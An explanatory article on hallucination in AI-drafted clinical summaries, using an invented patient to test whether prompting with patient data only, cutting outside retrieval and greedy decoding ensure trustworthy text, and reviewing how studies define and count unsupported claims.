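# Limiting hallucination in AI-written clinical text: generating only from patient data, deterministic decoding, and what these controls guarantee

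## How a language model writes a clinical summary, and the three controls

A clinical summary condenses all or part of a patient's record into a text that another person can act on. Clinicians used to write all of these summaries, but hospitals now use large language models to draft many of them. These models are programs that learn from very large collections of text how to continue a passage. The best-known fault of their drafts is hallucination, which is content that the source material contradicts or does not support. Three controls are often said to prevent it: giving the model only the patient's own data, cutting it off from outside sources, and making it always choose the most probable next word.

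### The texts and what goes into them

A discharge summary records what happened in hospital for whoever looks after the patient next. According to Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues in *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, it typically covers diagnoses, an account of the stay, medications, allergies and pathology results. One clinician often has to compile it, although many colleagues delivered the care and wrote the notes.

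Chart summaries are used at a different time, usually in the minutes before a visit. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford pilot in an ear, nose and throat clinic, where the model received a year of notes per patient and summarised symptoms, medications, imaging results and the reason for referral. In a second Stanford pilot, a model drafted summaries of a nurse's shift from charted observations, medications and measurements. Handover notes of this kind also cover transfers from intensive care to an ordinary ward, or from the emergency department to an inpatient bed.

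Letters and messages are shorter. At Memorial Hermann (2026), a Texas health system, a model drafts a plain-language note to the patient while the clinician reviews laboratory and imaging results. For visit notes, software records and transcribes the consultation, and a model writes the note from the transcript.

The largest usage figure is for chart summaries. Epic, which sells electronic health record software, reports that clinicians use its summary feature over 16 million times a month, nearly three times the figure for November 2025. Epic's own figure doesn't measure how closely anyone read the summaries. It is high partly because many hospitals use Epic's software. *Activated, Not Audited* (2026), a paper from Idem Labs, which sells audits of such tools, cites an industry count that puts Epic in 43.7% of acute hospitals at the start of 2026.

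A patient's record rarely goes into the model unchanged. Carenzo and colleagues describe how they prepared the records of 52 hospital stays at Imperial College Healthcare, a group of five London hospitals. Their software collected every document from each stay: the admission notes, ward round entries, specialty reviews, operation notes and results. It stripped out the formatting. After a first round of testing, the team also removed some nursing notes and other entries that the doctors considered less informative, along with any existing discharge summary, so that the model could not copy it. The software then joined the remaining notes into one long text, in the order they were created.

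Some of these texts were too long for the model, which could handle 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, including instructions and output. For those patients, the software split the text into five overlapping pieces and instructed the same model to remove repeated information from each without changing the wording or order. Their summaries were therefore based on notes that the model had already edited.

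Record selection means choosing which parts of a patient's own record go into the prompt, the text that the model receives. At Stanford, users pick data types and a time range from a menu. About a third of their sessions include every available data type, and more than half include records from other organisations. At Duke University's health system, a tool named Scout does more of the selection automatically, searching notes, laboratory results, medications, and pathology and imaging notes in several steps before it writes an answer. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 80,465 tasks on Scout in 11 months, 40.4% of them requests to summarise or synthesise.

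### An invented patient

One invented case serves as the example throughout. Mrs A, 74, comes into hospital with pneumonia. She takes metformin, a diabetes drug that the kidneys clear from the body. On day 1 her creatinine, a blood measure that rises when the kidneys work poorly, is 2.1 mg/dL, so her doctors pause the metformin. On day 4 her creatinine is 1.1 mg/dL. No note records whether anyone restarted the drug.

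Her notes also list a penicillin allergy, which a clinician copied forward from an older note, as clinicians often do. An allergy clinic ruled the allergy out three years ago, but its letter is not among the notes that the model receives. This could easily happen in practice. Between May and July 2026, Duke phased out the option to search a patient's whole history in Scout and replaced it with a two-year window, which would exclude a three-year-old letter.

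Now suppose that a model drafts Mrs A's discharge summary, and that the draft contains this sentence:

> Metformin was restarted.

The sentence is an unsupported claim, meaning that it neither appears in the supplied patient data nor follows from them. It might still be true, since someone may have given Mrs A the drug on day 5 without recording it. But nobody can learn that from the notes, and a family doctor who relies on the sentence may not notice that she went home without her diabetes treatment.

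Another sentence in the draft might be:

> She is allergic to penicillin.

This statement is faithful, meaning that it agrees with the supplied data, but it is false. A reader who checked it against the notes would find the matching entry and accept it. The error harms Mrs A the next time she has an infection and a doctor avoids the drug that would have suited her best.

Or the draft could deal with her kidneys as follows:

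> Creatinine was 2.1 mg/dL on admission and 1.1 on day 4.

Both numbers are correct. But if the summary includes nothing else on the subject, it leaves out that her metformin was held, and whoever takes over her care has no reason to ask whether she should restart it. This is an omission, meaning that clinically relevant information in the record is missing from the summary.

### How the model arrives at a sentence

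A language model produces text one token at a time. A short common word such as "held" is usually a single token, while a drug name may take two or three. The model reads the prompt, which contains its instructions and the patient's notes, as one sequence of tokens. It then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands comes next. These probabilities add up to one.

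A separate rule, the decoding rule, then picks one token. The software adds this token to the end of the input and runs the model again, repeating until the model produces an end-of-text marker. Many recent models use the same loop to generate intermediate reasoning before the text that the user sees.

When Mrs A's draft has reached the words "On admission, metformin was", the model might give "held" a probability of 0.72, "stopped" 0.15 and "continued" 0.04, with the remaining 0.09 spread thinly over all the other options (the figures are invented). Always choosing the most probable option gives "held". Choosing at random in proportion to the probabilities gives "held" about seven times in ten, but one time in twenty-five it gives "continued", which would contradict the notes.

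A few lines later, the draft may have reached "Creatinine improved to 1.1 and metformin was". Candidates for the next word include "restarted", "still" and "not". Nothing in the notes shows which is correct, but the model still computes a probability for each candidate, and the decoding rule picks one.

The probabilities come from training, in which an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers inside the model so that, across an enormous quantity of text, the token that actually came next receives a higher probability. Later training shapes the model to follow instructions. Parametric knowledge is what the model learns in training and can produce without being given a source. It may include the fact that doctors commonly restart metformin once a patient's kidneys have recovered. Each probability in Mrs A's summary therefore depends both on her notes and on patterns from the records, textbooks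 and web pages in the training text.

The basic loop has no step that checks a statement against a source. HIT Consultant (2026), a trade publication, made a similar point in its coverage of research from Mount Sinai in New York, reporting that the models predict the next word from the context and do not necessarily verify a medical claim against a store of established facts. A hospital that wants the summary compared with the record has to add that step, either in software or through a person.

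### The three controls

Each control acts at a different place in this process.

In from-context generation, the hospital puts the patient's data in the prompt and instructs the model to add nothing else. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, used a typical wording when they had models write the hospital-course section of discharge summaries. They begin the task with "Write only from the notes you are given" and then forbid the model to add any diagnosis, interpretation, causal explanation or degree of certainty that the notes do not contain. A finding described as "possible" in the notes must stay possible, and a negated finding must stay negated. The notes follow in chronological order.

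*From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026) sets a similar limit for physiological measurements. Its prompt for writing summaries for patients allows only claims that the record directly supports and prohibits guesses about missing measurements. A prompt described as using "only the patient's data" can still include data from other patients. From their second round of testing on, the Imperial team added four example cases to the prompt, each from a different patient, to show the model what a good summary looked like.

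Removing external retrieval means that the software adds no material from outside the patient's record, such as guidelines or drug references, to the prompt. Some hospital systems deliberately use outside sources. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a European university hospital that draws on medical literature as well as patient data. Scout's searches within a single chart are record selection, so a hospital can keep them when it cuts off outside sources.

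Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token. Developers usually request it by setting the temperature to zero. Temperature is a number that flattens or sharpens the model's probabilities before the decoder draws a token.

A hospital can adopt any of the controls without the others. Liu and colleagues combined their strict instruction with temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0, so their models drew tokens at random from the more probable candidates. *AegisVox* (2026), which deals with privacy in recorded speech, combines the instruction with a temperature of zero. Its prompt for turning a conversation into a clinical note tells the model to include only content that the transcript supports and not to fill in missing diagnoses, tests or treatments from "world knowledge". That phrase refers to parametric knowledge, which remains in the model whether or not the software retrieves outside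 information.

### The argument for trusting the summary

Behind the use of the three controls together lies an argument with four premises.

1. The model uses only what the hospital gives it.
2. What the hospital gives it is true and complete.
3. The most probable wording is the supported one.
4. The output never varies, so testing it once is enough.

From-context generation and the removal of outside sources are meant to secure premise 1. For Mrs A, this premise requires that her notes alone determine what the summary states about metformin, and that what usually happens to patients like her has no influence.

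Premise 2 is about the patient's record, which none of the three controls changes. It requires the penicillin entry to be correct and the supplied notes to contain everything the summary needs, including the allergy clinic's letter and what happened to the metformin after day 4.

Greedy decoding matters for both remaining premises. Premise 3 is that wording the notes support should have a higher probability than wording they don't, which is the reason to choose the top-ranked token rather than draw one at random. After "metformin was", then, the top-ranked continuation would have to be one that Mrs A's notes support. Premise 4 is that the process is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. A hospital could then generate her summary on Monday, have a doctor check it line by line, and count on getting the same text if it ran the software again on Tuesday with the same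 notes.

The proposed conclusion is that clinicians can trust the summary. The strong version, which would save them the most time, is that Mrs A's family doctor could act on the summary without opening the chart.

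## What counts as an unsupported claim, and how it is counted

If Mrs A's family doctor acts on her summary without opening the chart, the doctor is trusting that Mrs A's notes support every statement, that every statement is true of her, that the summary is complete, and that its content is clinically reasonable. A summary can have some of these four properties and lack the others.

The supplied data support a statement when they entail it, meaning that nobody could accept the data and consistently reject the statement. A statement is clinically reasonable if a competent clinician who knew the rest of the case would find it plausible. Completeness is a property of the summary as a whole rather than of any single statement.

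A statement can be supported by the patient's record and still be unreasonable. Suppose a nurse measured Mrs A's temperature on day 2 as 37.8 °C but typed 73.8. A model that copies the typed figure produces a supported statement that no clinician would believe.

| Sentence in the draft | Supported by the notes | True of Mrs A | Clinically reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metformin was restarted. | No | Unknown | Yes |
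| She is allergic to penicillin. | Yes | No | Yes |
| Her temperature on day 2 was 73.8 °C. | Yes | No | No |
| Creatinine was 2.1 mg/dL on admission and 1.1 on day 4. | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The creatinine sentence passes every test in the table, but a summary with nothing else about her kidneys is incomplete. The metformin sentence is the hardest to classify when counting errors, because it is reasonable but unsupported.

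Researchers have used "hallucination" for failures of several of these properties. Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, measured support, so a correct statement counted as unfaithful if the source lacked it. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, defined a medical hallucination as any misleading medical content that a model generates. Mrs A's penicillin sentence is a hallucination under that definition, even though the model copied it correctly. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* calls hallucination an umbrella term whose meaning is still evolving, and lists seven kinds of error under it, including outdated medical facts, fabricated references and failure to follow instructions.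 A hospital that reads a hallucination rate in a vendor's brochure therefore needs to know which failures the vendor counted.

### Contradictions and additions

An unsupported statement may contradict the notes or add something they don't contain. For example, "Metformin was continued on admission" contradicts the day 1 entry, while "Metformin was restarted" is an addition because no entry mentions a restart. A checker can identify a contradiction from a single entry but has to search all the notes to confirm an addition.

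Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, sorted the hallucinated sentences that doctors had found in AI-written consultation notes. Of these, 43% were fabrications and 30% negated a clinically relevant fact. In the rest, the model had mixed up unrelated topics or stated a cause that nobody had mentioned.

Invented causes show that the line between the two kinds isn't always sharp. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model-written narrative in which a patient was intubated because of worsening septic shock. According to the notes, doctors intubated him for procedures. Clinicians in the study sorted 13,290 statements about 100 patients into "Supported", "Not Supported" and "Not Addressed". "Not Addressed" means that the notes don't mention the matter. "Not Supported" covers both contradictions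 and statements that are only partly right, such as the one about the intubation.

The three clinicians who labelled each statement agreed much more about what the notes support than about what counts as an error. They agreed 88.5% of the time on the smallest checkable claims in AI-written text. Agreement was 34.0% where at least one of them had chosen "Not Supported" and 31.1% where at least one had chosen "Not Addressed". Part of this drop occurs because selecting claims with an objection removes all those that everyone accepted. But when three people split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, so figures near a third suggest that the clinicians were usually divided when anyone objected.

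### Four hard cases

Some of that disagreement comes from statements that are neither copied nor plainly invented.

The easiest case is a synonym. A patient says he takes Zestril, and the note lists lisinopril, the generic name for the same drug. Anyone who knows both names has to accept the statement, so the source entails it. Yet a rule that bars outside knowledge would reject it. *AgenticSum* (2026) uses such a rule in its grading prompt, which treats any statement that requires inference, clinical reasoning or prior medical knowledge as not entailed.

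The next case is a diagnosis inferred from test results. Mrs A's creatinine fell from 2.1 to 1.1 mg/dL in three days, and many doctors would write "acute kidney injury, resolved", although no note contains those words. The results make the diagnosis likely but don't prove it, since a faulty first measurement could produce the same two numbers. Liu and colleagues instructed their models to add no diagnosis that the notes lack, which would exclude this one.

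A standard follow-up plan is harder to defend. "Repeat kidney function tests in one week" would be sensible advice for Mrs A, but in the plan section of a discharge summary it also implies that someone at the hospital decided on the test. Nobody did, and the family doctor may assume that the hospital has booked it.

The last case is "no known allergies" in the summary of a patient whose notes contain nothing about allergies. Clinicians write this phrase after asking the patient. A model that writes it has turned missing information into a negative finding, and the next prescriber has no reason to ask. Asgari and colleagues told their model to write "[NOT MENTIONED]" where a transcript lacked an item. In some of the same prompts, they also told it always to document whether drug allergies were present, which conflicts with the first instruction when nobody raised the subject.

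### The same notes under two rules

*Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) shows by experiment how much the choice of rule matters. A language model wrote SOAP notes from 100 anonymised consultation transcripts. A SOAP note records a visit in four parts: what the patient reports, what the clinician finds, the assessment and the plan. Another model then graded each claim in the notes, once under literal instructions and once under instructions that allowed for clinical inference.

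The literal instructions were to flag anything not directly stated in the conversation. The mean hallucination rate was 35.2%. The flagged claims included "nausea without emesis", because the patient had said "vomiting".

Under the inference-aware instructions, the grader had to accept paraphrases, standard summary phrases and any inference that a trained clinician would reasonably draw. It still had to reject invented drugs, doses and tests, diagnoses with no basis in the symptoms, and contradictions. For each claim, the software also looked up related entries in medical terminologies and drug lists, and the grader compared the claim with facts from the whole conversation. With these changes, the mean rate of unsupported claims was 9.1%, compared with 10.4% when human annotators assessed the same notes.

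The notes were the same, so the change in grading accounts for the entire fall of 26 percentage points. Vachhani and colleagues, who work at the company Augnito, take the closeness of 9.1% to 10.4% as a sign that their grader judges much as clinicians do. The similar averages are weaker evidence than they look, because two graders can reach the same average while flagging different claims. The experiment also changed the instructions and the reference material at the same time, so the contribution of each is unclear.

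Their best argument for the looser rule is a case where literal grading penalized sound medical reasoning. A patient with a penicillin allergy was waiting for a test for *H. pylori*, a stomach bacterium that doctors often treat with a penicillin. The note included a plan to use a regimen without penicillin if the test came back positive. The literal grader flagged the plan because the doctor hadn't stated it explicitly. Tuning a model to score well under such grading would train it to leave out a useful warning.

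In the same consultation, the inference-aware grader applied the looser rule and accepted "Consider GI referral if symptoms persist" because guidelines recommend it, although the doctor never mentioned a referral. It also accepted "Alert, in no acute distress" as a standard phrase for a patient with normal vital signs, but the transcript contains no vital signs. The sample note gives the patient's age as 54, which is not in the conversation, and describes a "15 pack-year" smoking history. A pack-year means smoking a pack a day for a year, but the patient had said only that he smoked for about fifteen years.

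One argument for strict matching is that a model's inventions tend to be plausible, because they come from what usually happens to similar patients, so a grader who accepts whatever is plausible will miss them. For example, an invented statement that "metformin was restarted" could pass an inference-aware check because doctors commonly restart the drug once the kidneys recover. Inference-aware checking also requires someone to decide which inferences are valid, and the clinicians in the study by Chung and colleagues often disagreed on such judgements.

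Strict grading can also produce too many false alarms. If the inference-aware verdicts are right, about three in four of the literal grader's flags were wrong, and a clinician who saw that many would soon stop reading them. For a discharge summary, a reasonable compromise is to accept synonyms and plain restatements, and to send inferred diagnoses and unrecorded plans to the doctor who signs it. That doctor can adopt an inference as a clinical judgement, whereas a family doctor who reads the summary later can't tell which statements were inferred.

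### Doctors' own summaries

Under a strict rule, most of the facts in doctors' own discharge summaries can count as unsupported. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split doctors' summaries of 200 hospital stays into single facts, then looked for each fact in the earlier notes. A fact counted as supported only if the notes contained a direct statement or an unambiguous paraphrase of it. The notes supported 18.8% of the 33,522 facts that doctors had written, compared with 65.4% and 63.5% of the facts in summaries by two language models.

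Doctors did not invent all of the four fifths of their text that counted as unsupported. They had talked to the patients and made decisions on the day of discharge that no earlier note contained. The records came from MIMIC-III, a public research collection that, as Chung and colleagues point out, lacks notes from ordinary wards and outpatient clinics. The checking method may also increase the unsupported share. When the notes were too long to check at once, the software divided them and counted a fact as supported only if one portion contained all of it. "Creatinine fell from 2.1 to 1.1" could fail if the two results were in different portions.

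The doctors and the models wrote similar numbers of supported facts, between 6,300 and 7,600 each, but the doctors also added about 27,000 unsupported ones. Scoring an AI draft by its resemblance to the doctor's version therefore largely rewards the model for matching facts it could not have drawn from its input. ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap, behaved this way. For one of the models, its correlation with agreement on unsupported content was 0.49, compared with only 0.10 for supported content.

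Training on doctors' summaries raises the same problem. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied it in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, using models that are now old. They worked with the plain-language summaries that patients receive at discharge and treated one section of the doctors' notes, the brief hospital course, as the only source of facts about the patient.

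Two final-year medical students marked every error by hand, using eleven labels. Nine were for unsupported content: a condition, procedure, medication, time, location, number, name, word or anything else. The other two were for statements that contradicted the source and statements that contradicted general medical knowledge. The students marked the shortest stretch of text they would have to replace to correct the sentence, with only one error per stretch. "You received Tylenol and ciprofloxacin" therefore counted as two errors if the notes mentioned neither drug.

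The protocol allowed some inference but required support for specific details. General advice such as "please take your medications as prescribed" and anything that any doctor would know needed no support. For example, if the notes recorded a drug-eluting stent, the summary could mention two blood-thinning drugs. "Neurology evaluated your EEG" was acceptable when the notes mentioned the brain-wave recording, but "Neuro Epilepsy Service evaluated your EEG" was an error unless the notes named that department. A follow-up appointment that the notes didn't mention was also an error.

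Even with these rulings, annotating each summary still took 12 to 18 minutes, and both students had independently found only 59% of the final annotations in the AI-written summaries.

In 100 summaries written by doctors, the students marked 286 unsupported or contradicted items. Hegselmann and colleagues stress that most of these shouldn't count as doctors' errors, since the doctor may have relied on another part of the chart or on something unrecorded. But a model is trained only on the notes and the finished summaries, so it learns to include details that the notes lack.

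To test this, the team cleaned the 100 summaries by removing or replacing every marked item. They trained one copy of Llama 2 on the originals and another on the cleaned set, then had both summarise the same 20 cases. The copy trained on the originals averaged 2.60 hallucinations per summary, compared with 1.55 for the copy trained on the cleaned set. The number of missing key facts hardly changed (3.77 and 3.73), so the improvement did not come from leaving things out. In one example, the notes mentioned a suggestion to increase a patient's metformin after discharge. The copy trained on the originals generated an instruction to take 1000 mg twice a day, a made-up dose.

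GPT-4 received no extra training, only five example summaries in its prompt. It averaged 0.70 hallucinations per summary with the original examples and 0.40 with the cleaned ones, or 14 versus 8 across 20 summaries. Hegselmann and colleagues call this difference marginal. With no examples the average was 0.45, so the cleaned examples may have done little more than avoid the harm that the originals did. Hospitals still put examples in prompts, as the Imperial team did with its four cases, and any unsupported detail in those examples could lead the model to add unsupported details too.

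### Sentences, claims and documents

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such studies. The rates differ partly because researchers use different models, tasks and definitions, and count different units.

Chung and colleagues divided the same texts into 4,182 sentences and into 9,108 atomic claims, the smallest statements that someone can check on their own. At that ratio, about 2.2 claims per sentence, a 10-sentence summary contains 22 claims. If one claim is wrong, the summary's error rate is 10% by sentence, 4.5% by claim and 100% by document.

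Whole-document figures also depend on how strict the assessor is. In *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025), two clinicians rated summaries on a five-point scale and found 97 of 104 clinically accurate. A summary with one trivial error might well pass such a test, even though a sentence-by-sentence count would include the error.

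The number of unsupported claims also depends on the length of the summary. In *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information*, which used intensive care records, assessors found four hallucinations in the summaries from one version of GPT-4 and none in those from ChatGPT or Llama 2. But the ChatGPT and Llama 2 summaries left out important events and made fewer statements, so they had fewer chances to be wrong.

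Converting a rate from one unit to another requires an assumption about how errors fall. The figure of 1.47% is a rate per sentence, from the consultation notes that Asgari and colleagues examined. At that rate, the chance that a given sentence is free of hallucination is 0.9853. If errors are independent, so that one unsupported sentence makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all 25 sentences of a note are clean is 0.9853 multiplied by itself 25 times:

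1 − 0.9853²⁵ ≈ 1 − 0.69 = 0.31

About 31% of such notes would contain at least one unsupported sentence. For a summary of 50 sentences the figure would be 52%.

Errors probably aren't independent. A model's earlier output affects what it writes next, so if a draft wrongly says "Metformin was restarted", a later sentence may well tell the patient to keep taking it at home. Hegselmann and colleagues counted such repeats as separate errors. An invented consultation with vascular surgeons, followed by what "they" recommended, counted as two. Errors also clustered in their Llama 2 results. If errors were independent, the standard deviation of the number per summary would be roughly the square root of the mean, or 1.2 for a mean of 1.55. The actual standard deviation was 1.99.

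When unsupported sentences cluster in the same notes, fewer notes are affected, but the average number per note stays the same. At a rate of 1.47% of sentences, 100 notes of 25 sentences each would contain about 37 unsupported sentences. If these occurred independently, they would affect about 31 notes. If they always occurred three to a note, they would affect only about 12.

Errors can also cluster by set-up. Asgari and colleagues tried 18 combinations of prompts and procedures, and one of them produced 54 of the 191 hallucinated sentences behind the 1.47% figure. A hospital runs one set-up, and its rate may be far above or below the average. The hospital may also need to check a larger sample of notes to estimate that rate. If 31% of notes contain an error, a check of 20 notes will almost certainly find one, but if the errors are concentrated in 12% of notes, there is about an 8% chance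 that all 20 will be free of errors.

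## Giving the model only the patient's data

From-context generation makes Mrs A's notes the main influence on most of what the model writes, but never the only one. The first premise of the argument for trusting her summary, that the model uses only what the hospital gives it, is therefore not strictly true.

### Conditioning and confinement

Before the software picks a token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. It converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

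p_i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_V))

Here s_i is the score of token i, V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and e is about 2.718. Since e raised to any power is greater than zero, every token keeps some probability, however small. The instruction "use only these notes" is more text in the prompt and, like the notes, it raises some scores and lowers others. This conditions the output by changing how likely each continuation is. To confine the output to the notes, the software would have to make unsupported continuations impossible.

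The scores also depend on parametric knowledge, which the model acquires in training and no instruction can remove. A hospital wouldn't want to remove it, because without it the model couldn't interpret "Cr" as creatinine or recognize that a patient isn't taking a drug her doctors have "held". The model also learns from that training what usually happens next in a patient's care.

Suppose Mrs A's draft has reached "Creatinine improved to 1.1 and metformin was". The probabilities below are invented.

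| Next word | Notes only | Notes plus "use only these notes" |
|---|---|---|
| restarted | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| not | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| still | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| held | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| all others | 0.15 | 0.10 |

The instruction cuts the probability of "restarted" by a third, but it is still the most likely word. Doctors usually restart metformin once the kidneys recover, so similar sentences in the training text usually end that way. Alternatives such as "not restarted" and "still on hold at discharge" are also unsupported, because no note records what anyone did about the drug after pausing it. A supported version would be "held on day 1, with no restart recorded". Discharge summaries probably contain few such sentences, since the doctor writing the summary can ask a colleague what happened.

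Gaps in real notes have led a model to invent details. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 notes with blanks where software had removed identifying details. The prompt ended with "Do not include any additional information not present in the note." GPT-4 still filled in blanks. This was the most common kind of hallucination in the study, accounting for 15 of the 48 that reviewers categorised. In the most harmful case, GPT-4 wrote that a patient had vertigo, "likely due to a stroke", when the actual diagnosis was a migraine.

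A model can also add typical features of a disease that the patient's notes don't mention. In *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry*, a model extracted clues from psychiatric interview notes and sometimes included disturbed sleep for a depressed patient whose notes didn't mention sleep. It also inferred earlier diagnoses or treatment from notes that described only persistent symptoms. Reviewers couldn't verify 30.2% of the 997 clues it drew from the Korean notes, compared with 13.4% of the 1,003 it drew from English translations of the same notes. The patients' information was essentially the same in both languages, so the difference came mostly from how well the model handled each language. Some errors were mistranslations, such as "grandmother" for "mother".

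### What a hard restriction would look like

Software can restrict a model's output by setting the scores of forbidden tokens to minus infinity, which makes their probability exactly zero. The difficulty is deciding which tokens to forbid. Suppose the software allowed only words that occur in Mrs A's notes. If the notes mentioned metformin and a nurse had written "IV fluids restarted", the model could still write "metformin restarted", which the notes don't support even though they contain both words.

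The restriction therefore has to apply to larger units. A program could copy whole entries with their dates, or take the drug, dose and status from the medication list and print them in fixed positions. Neither method could produce "Metformin was restarted" for Mrs A unless her record already contained that statement. But both lose much of a language model's usefulness, because copying entries doesn't combine six days of notes into a readable paragraph.

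Restricting the format is easier but guarantees less. In some experiments, Asgari and colleagues had GPT-4 return its notes in a fixed structure of named fields, so that the notes would fit into a patient record system. Such a structure can ensure that a note has a "History" field, but the model can still write anything in it. The best version of this set-up still produced three hallucinations in 25 notes.

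A nursing handover system in Taiwan uses conditioning for some sections and confinement for others. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how three hospitals run by Taipei Medical University connected Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to their nursing records. The software requests each section of the handover separately and supplies only the data for that section, such as the last 48 hours of laboratory results. All the prompts instruct the model to use only this input and to introduce no new values, assumptions or inferences.

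During early testing, the model sometimes added an average body temperature that wasn't in the record. The team tightened the prompts and required a nurse to review and confirm every handover. They still considered the risk clinically unacceptable for vital signs, so they stopped using the model for that section. The software now displays the recorded values directly.

An average can be calculated from the patient's readings alone, but it can hide an abnormal one. Readings of 36.8, 37.0 and 39.4 °C average 37.7 °C, so a nurse who saw only the average would miss a high fever. Chen and colleagues don't report whether the model's averages were correct. They also didn't measure how often it hallucinated, so their decision is evidence only of what one team was willing to accept after trying a strict prompt.

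The model still writes the other sections, including the recommendations, where it can't literally follow the general instruction to make no inferences. For that section, the model is prompted to give priority interventions, monitoring requirements and preventive measures "based on the provided data". To recommend a preventive measure that no clinician has recorded, it has to make an inference using what it learned in training.

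### When models override the evidence

A model may also answer from parametric knowledge when the prompt contains relevant evidence. *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG* (Elchafei, Swain and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened in 28.4% of medical cases, while missing evidence explained only 7.0%. The definitions behind these figures support a narrower conclusion than that models often ignore the evidence they are given.

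The "cases" are 11,007 sub-questions, which the team produced by having a model split 1,500 medical questions. The original questions were based on clinical guidelines and reference texts, not patient records. For each sub-question, software retrieved the five most similar passages from the source documents. Three models then answered in three modes. In strict mode, they were instructed to use only the passages and to reply "NO_ANSWER" if these didn't clearly support an answer. In soft mode, they could also use general knowledge, and in the last mode they received no passages.

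Elchafei and colleagues labelled a case "overridden" when the search had found relevant passages and strict mode failed, but one of the other two modes succeeded. They counted a reply of "NO_ANSWER" as a failure, even when the model was following the strict-mode prompt. This happened in their worked example, which comes from a set of general-knowledge questions. Asked which Oklahoma player in the 1951 Sugar Bowl won the Heisman Trophy, the model in strict mode replied "NO_ANSWER" to both sub-questions. In the other modes it correctly named Billy Vessels. The paper labels both sub-questions "overridden", although it describes the evidence for one of them as insufficient to fully support the answer.

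The results for the individual models raise another doubt:

| Model | Evidence overridden | Evidence missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.5% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 34.4% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.2% | 0.1% |
| Average | 28.4% | 7.0% |

All three models answered the same sub-questions, using passages supplied by the same search method. If the last column measured only whether evidence was missing, its figures should be almost identical. They differ by a factor of 200, so the label must depend heavily on how each model behaved. Missing evidence was the more common problem for Gemini, but the averages don't show this.

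The 28.4% figure therefore doesn't measure how often a model with strict instructions departs from a patient's chart, but the experiment does show that permission to use general knowledge often changes the answer. On complex medical questions, Gemini's answers scored 0.176 for word overlap with the reference answers in strict mode, 0.357 in soft mode and 0.340 without any passages. Declining to answer lowers this score, but a discharge summary needs the model to decline when the notes lack the information, as they do for Mrs A's metformin.

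Models also misstate facts that are in the source. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* tested summaries of reports on thrombectomy, a procedure to remove a clot from an artery in the brain. Four models had hallucination rates of 23–25%, and 44.74% of the hallucinations concerned which side of the body the vessel was on. The study attributes such errors to how often these reports repeat sides and vessel names, which makes it easier for a model to combine them wrongly. These were small models with extra training on the task, so the rates may not apply to the larger ones that hospitals buy. But an instruction to add nothing does little to prevent this kind of error, in which the model attaches the wrong detail to a real event.

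### What remains in systems that write from the record

The most detailed count comes from Asgari and colleagues, whose figure of 1.47% of sentences appeared earlier. They used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, with the temperature at zero, to write notes from 25 transcripts of mock primary care consultations. They repeated this with different prompts and procedures, for a total of 18 experiments and 450 notes. In one experiment, clinicians wrote the notes for comparison.

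Two doctors checked every sentence against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. They marked 191 of 12,999 sentences as hallucinated. Of these, 84 were major, meaning they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan section. One note, for example, included an urgent referral to an emergency department that nobody had mentioned in the consultation.

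The largest effect in the study came from having the model first extract a list of facts from the transcript, then write the note from that list. This produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, compared with nine when the model wrote directly from the transcript with a structured prompt. Each experiment produced about 720 sentences on average, so the rate was roughly 7.5% of sentences with the list and 1.2% without it. Asgari and colleagues had expected the list to help the model organise the details precisely, but it may have removed the context that shows how facts relate, leaving the model to reconstruct it. Hospitals that use a model to shorten or edit notes before summarising them, as the Imperial team did for its longest records, should test that step separately.

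Changes in wording had smaller and less certain effects. One revision of the structured prompt reduced major hallucinations from four to one. The revision added an "unknown" status for problems that the transcript left unclear and asked for all important negative findings. It also dropped the sentence "Every decision you take is life or death and must be 100% accurate."

Asgari and colleagues describe the change as a 75% reduction, but this is based on a total of five major hallucinations. If both prompts were equally likely to produce one, a split at least as uneven as four to one would occur about 38% of the time. The increase from nine to 54 is much too large to be chance. In the experiments with a fixed structure of named fields, three rounds of prompt changes reduced the total from four hallucinations to three, which could easily be chance.

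Williams and colleagues also used this version of GPT-4 at temperature zero, but their headline figure looks much worse. Of its summaries of 100 visits to the emergency department of the University of California, San Francisco, 42% contained a hallucination. For GPT-3.5, an older model, the figure was 64%. Two emergency medicine residents compared each summary with the doctor's note. They counted a statement as a hallucination only if the correct information was missing from the note. They classed statements that contradicted the note as "inaccuracies", which appeared in 10% of GPT-4's summaries.

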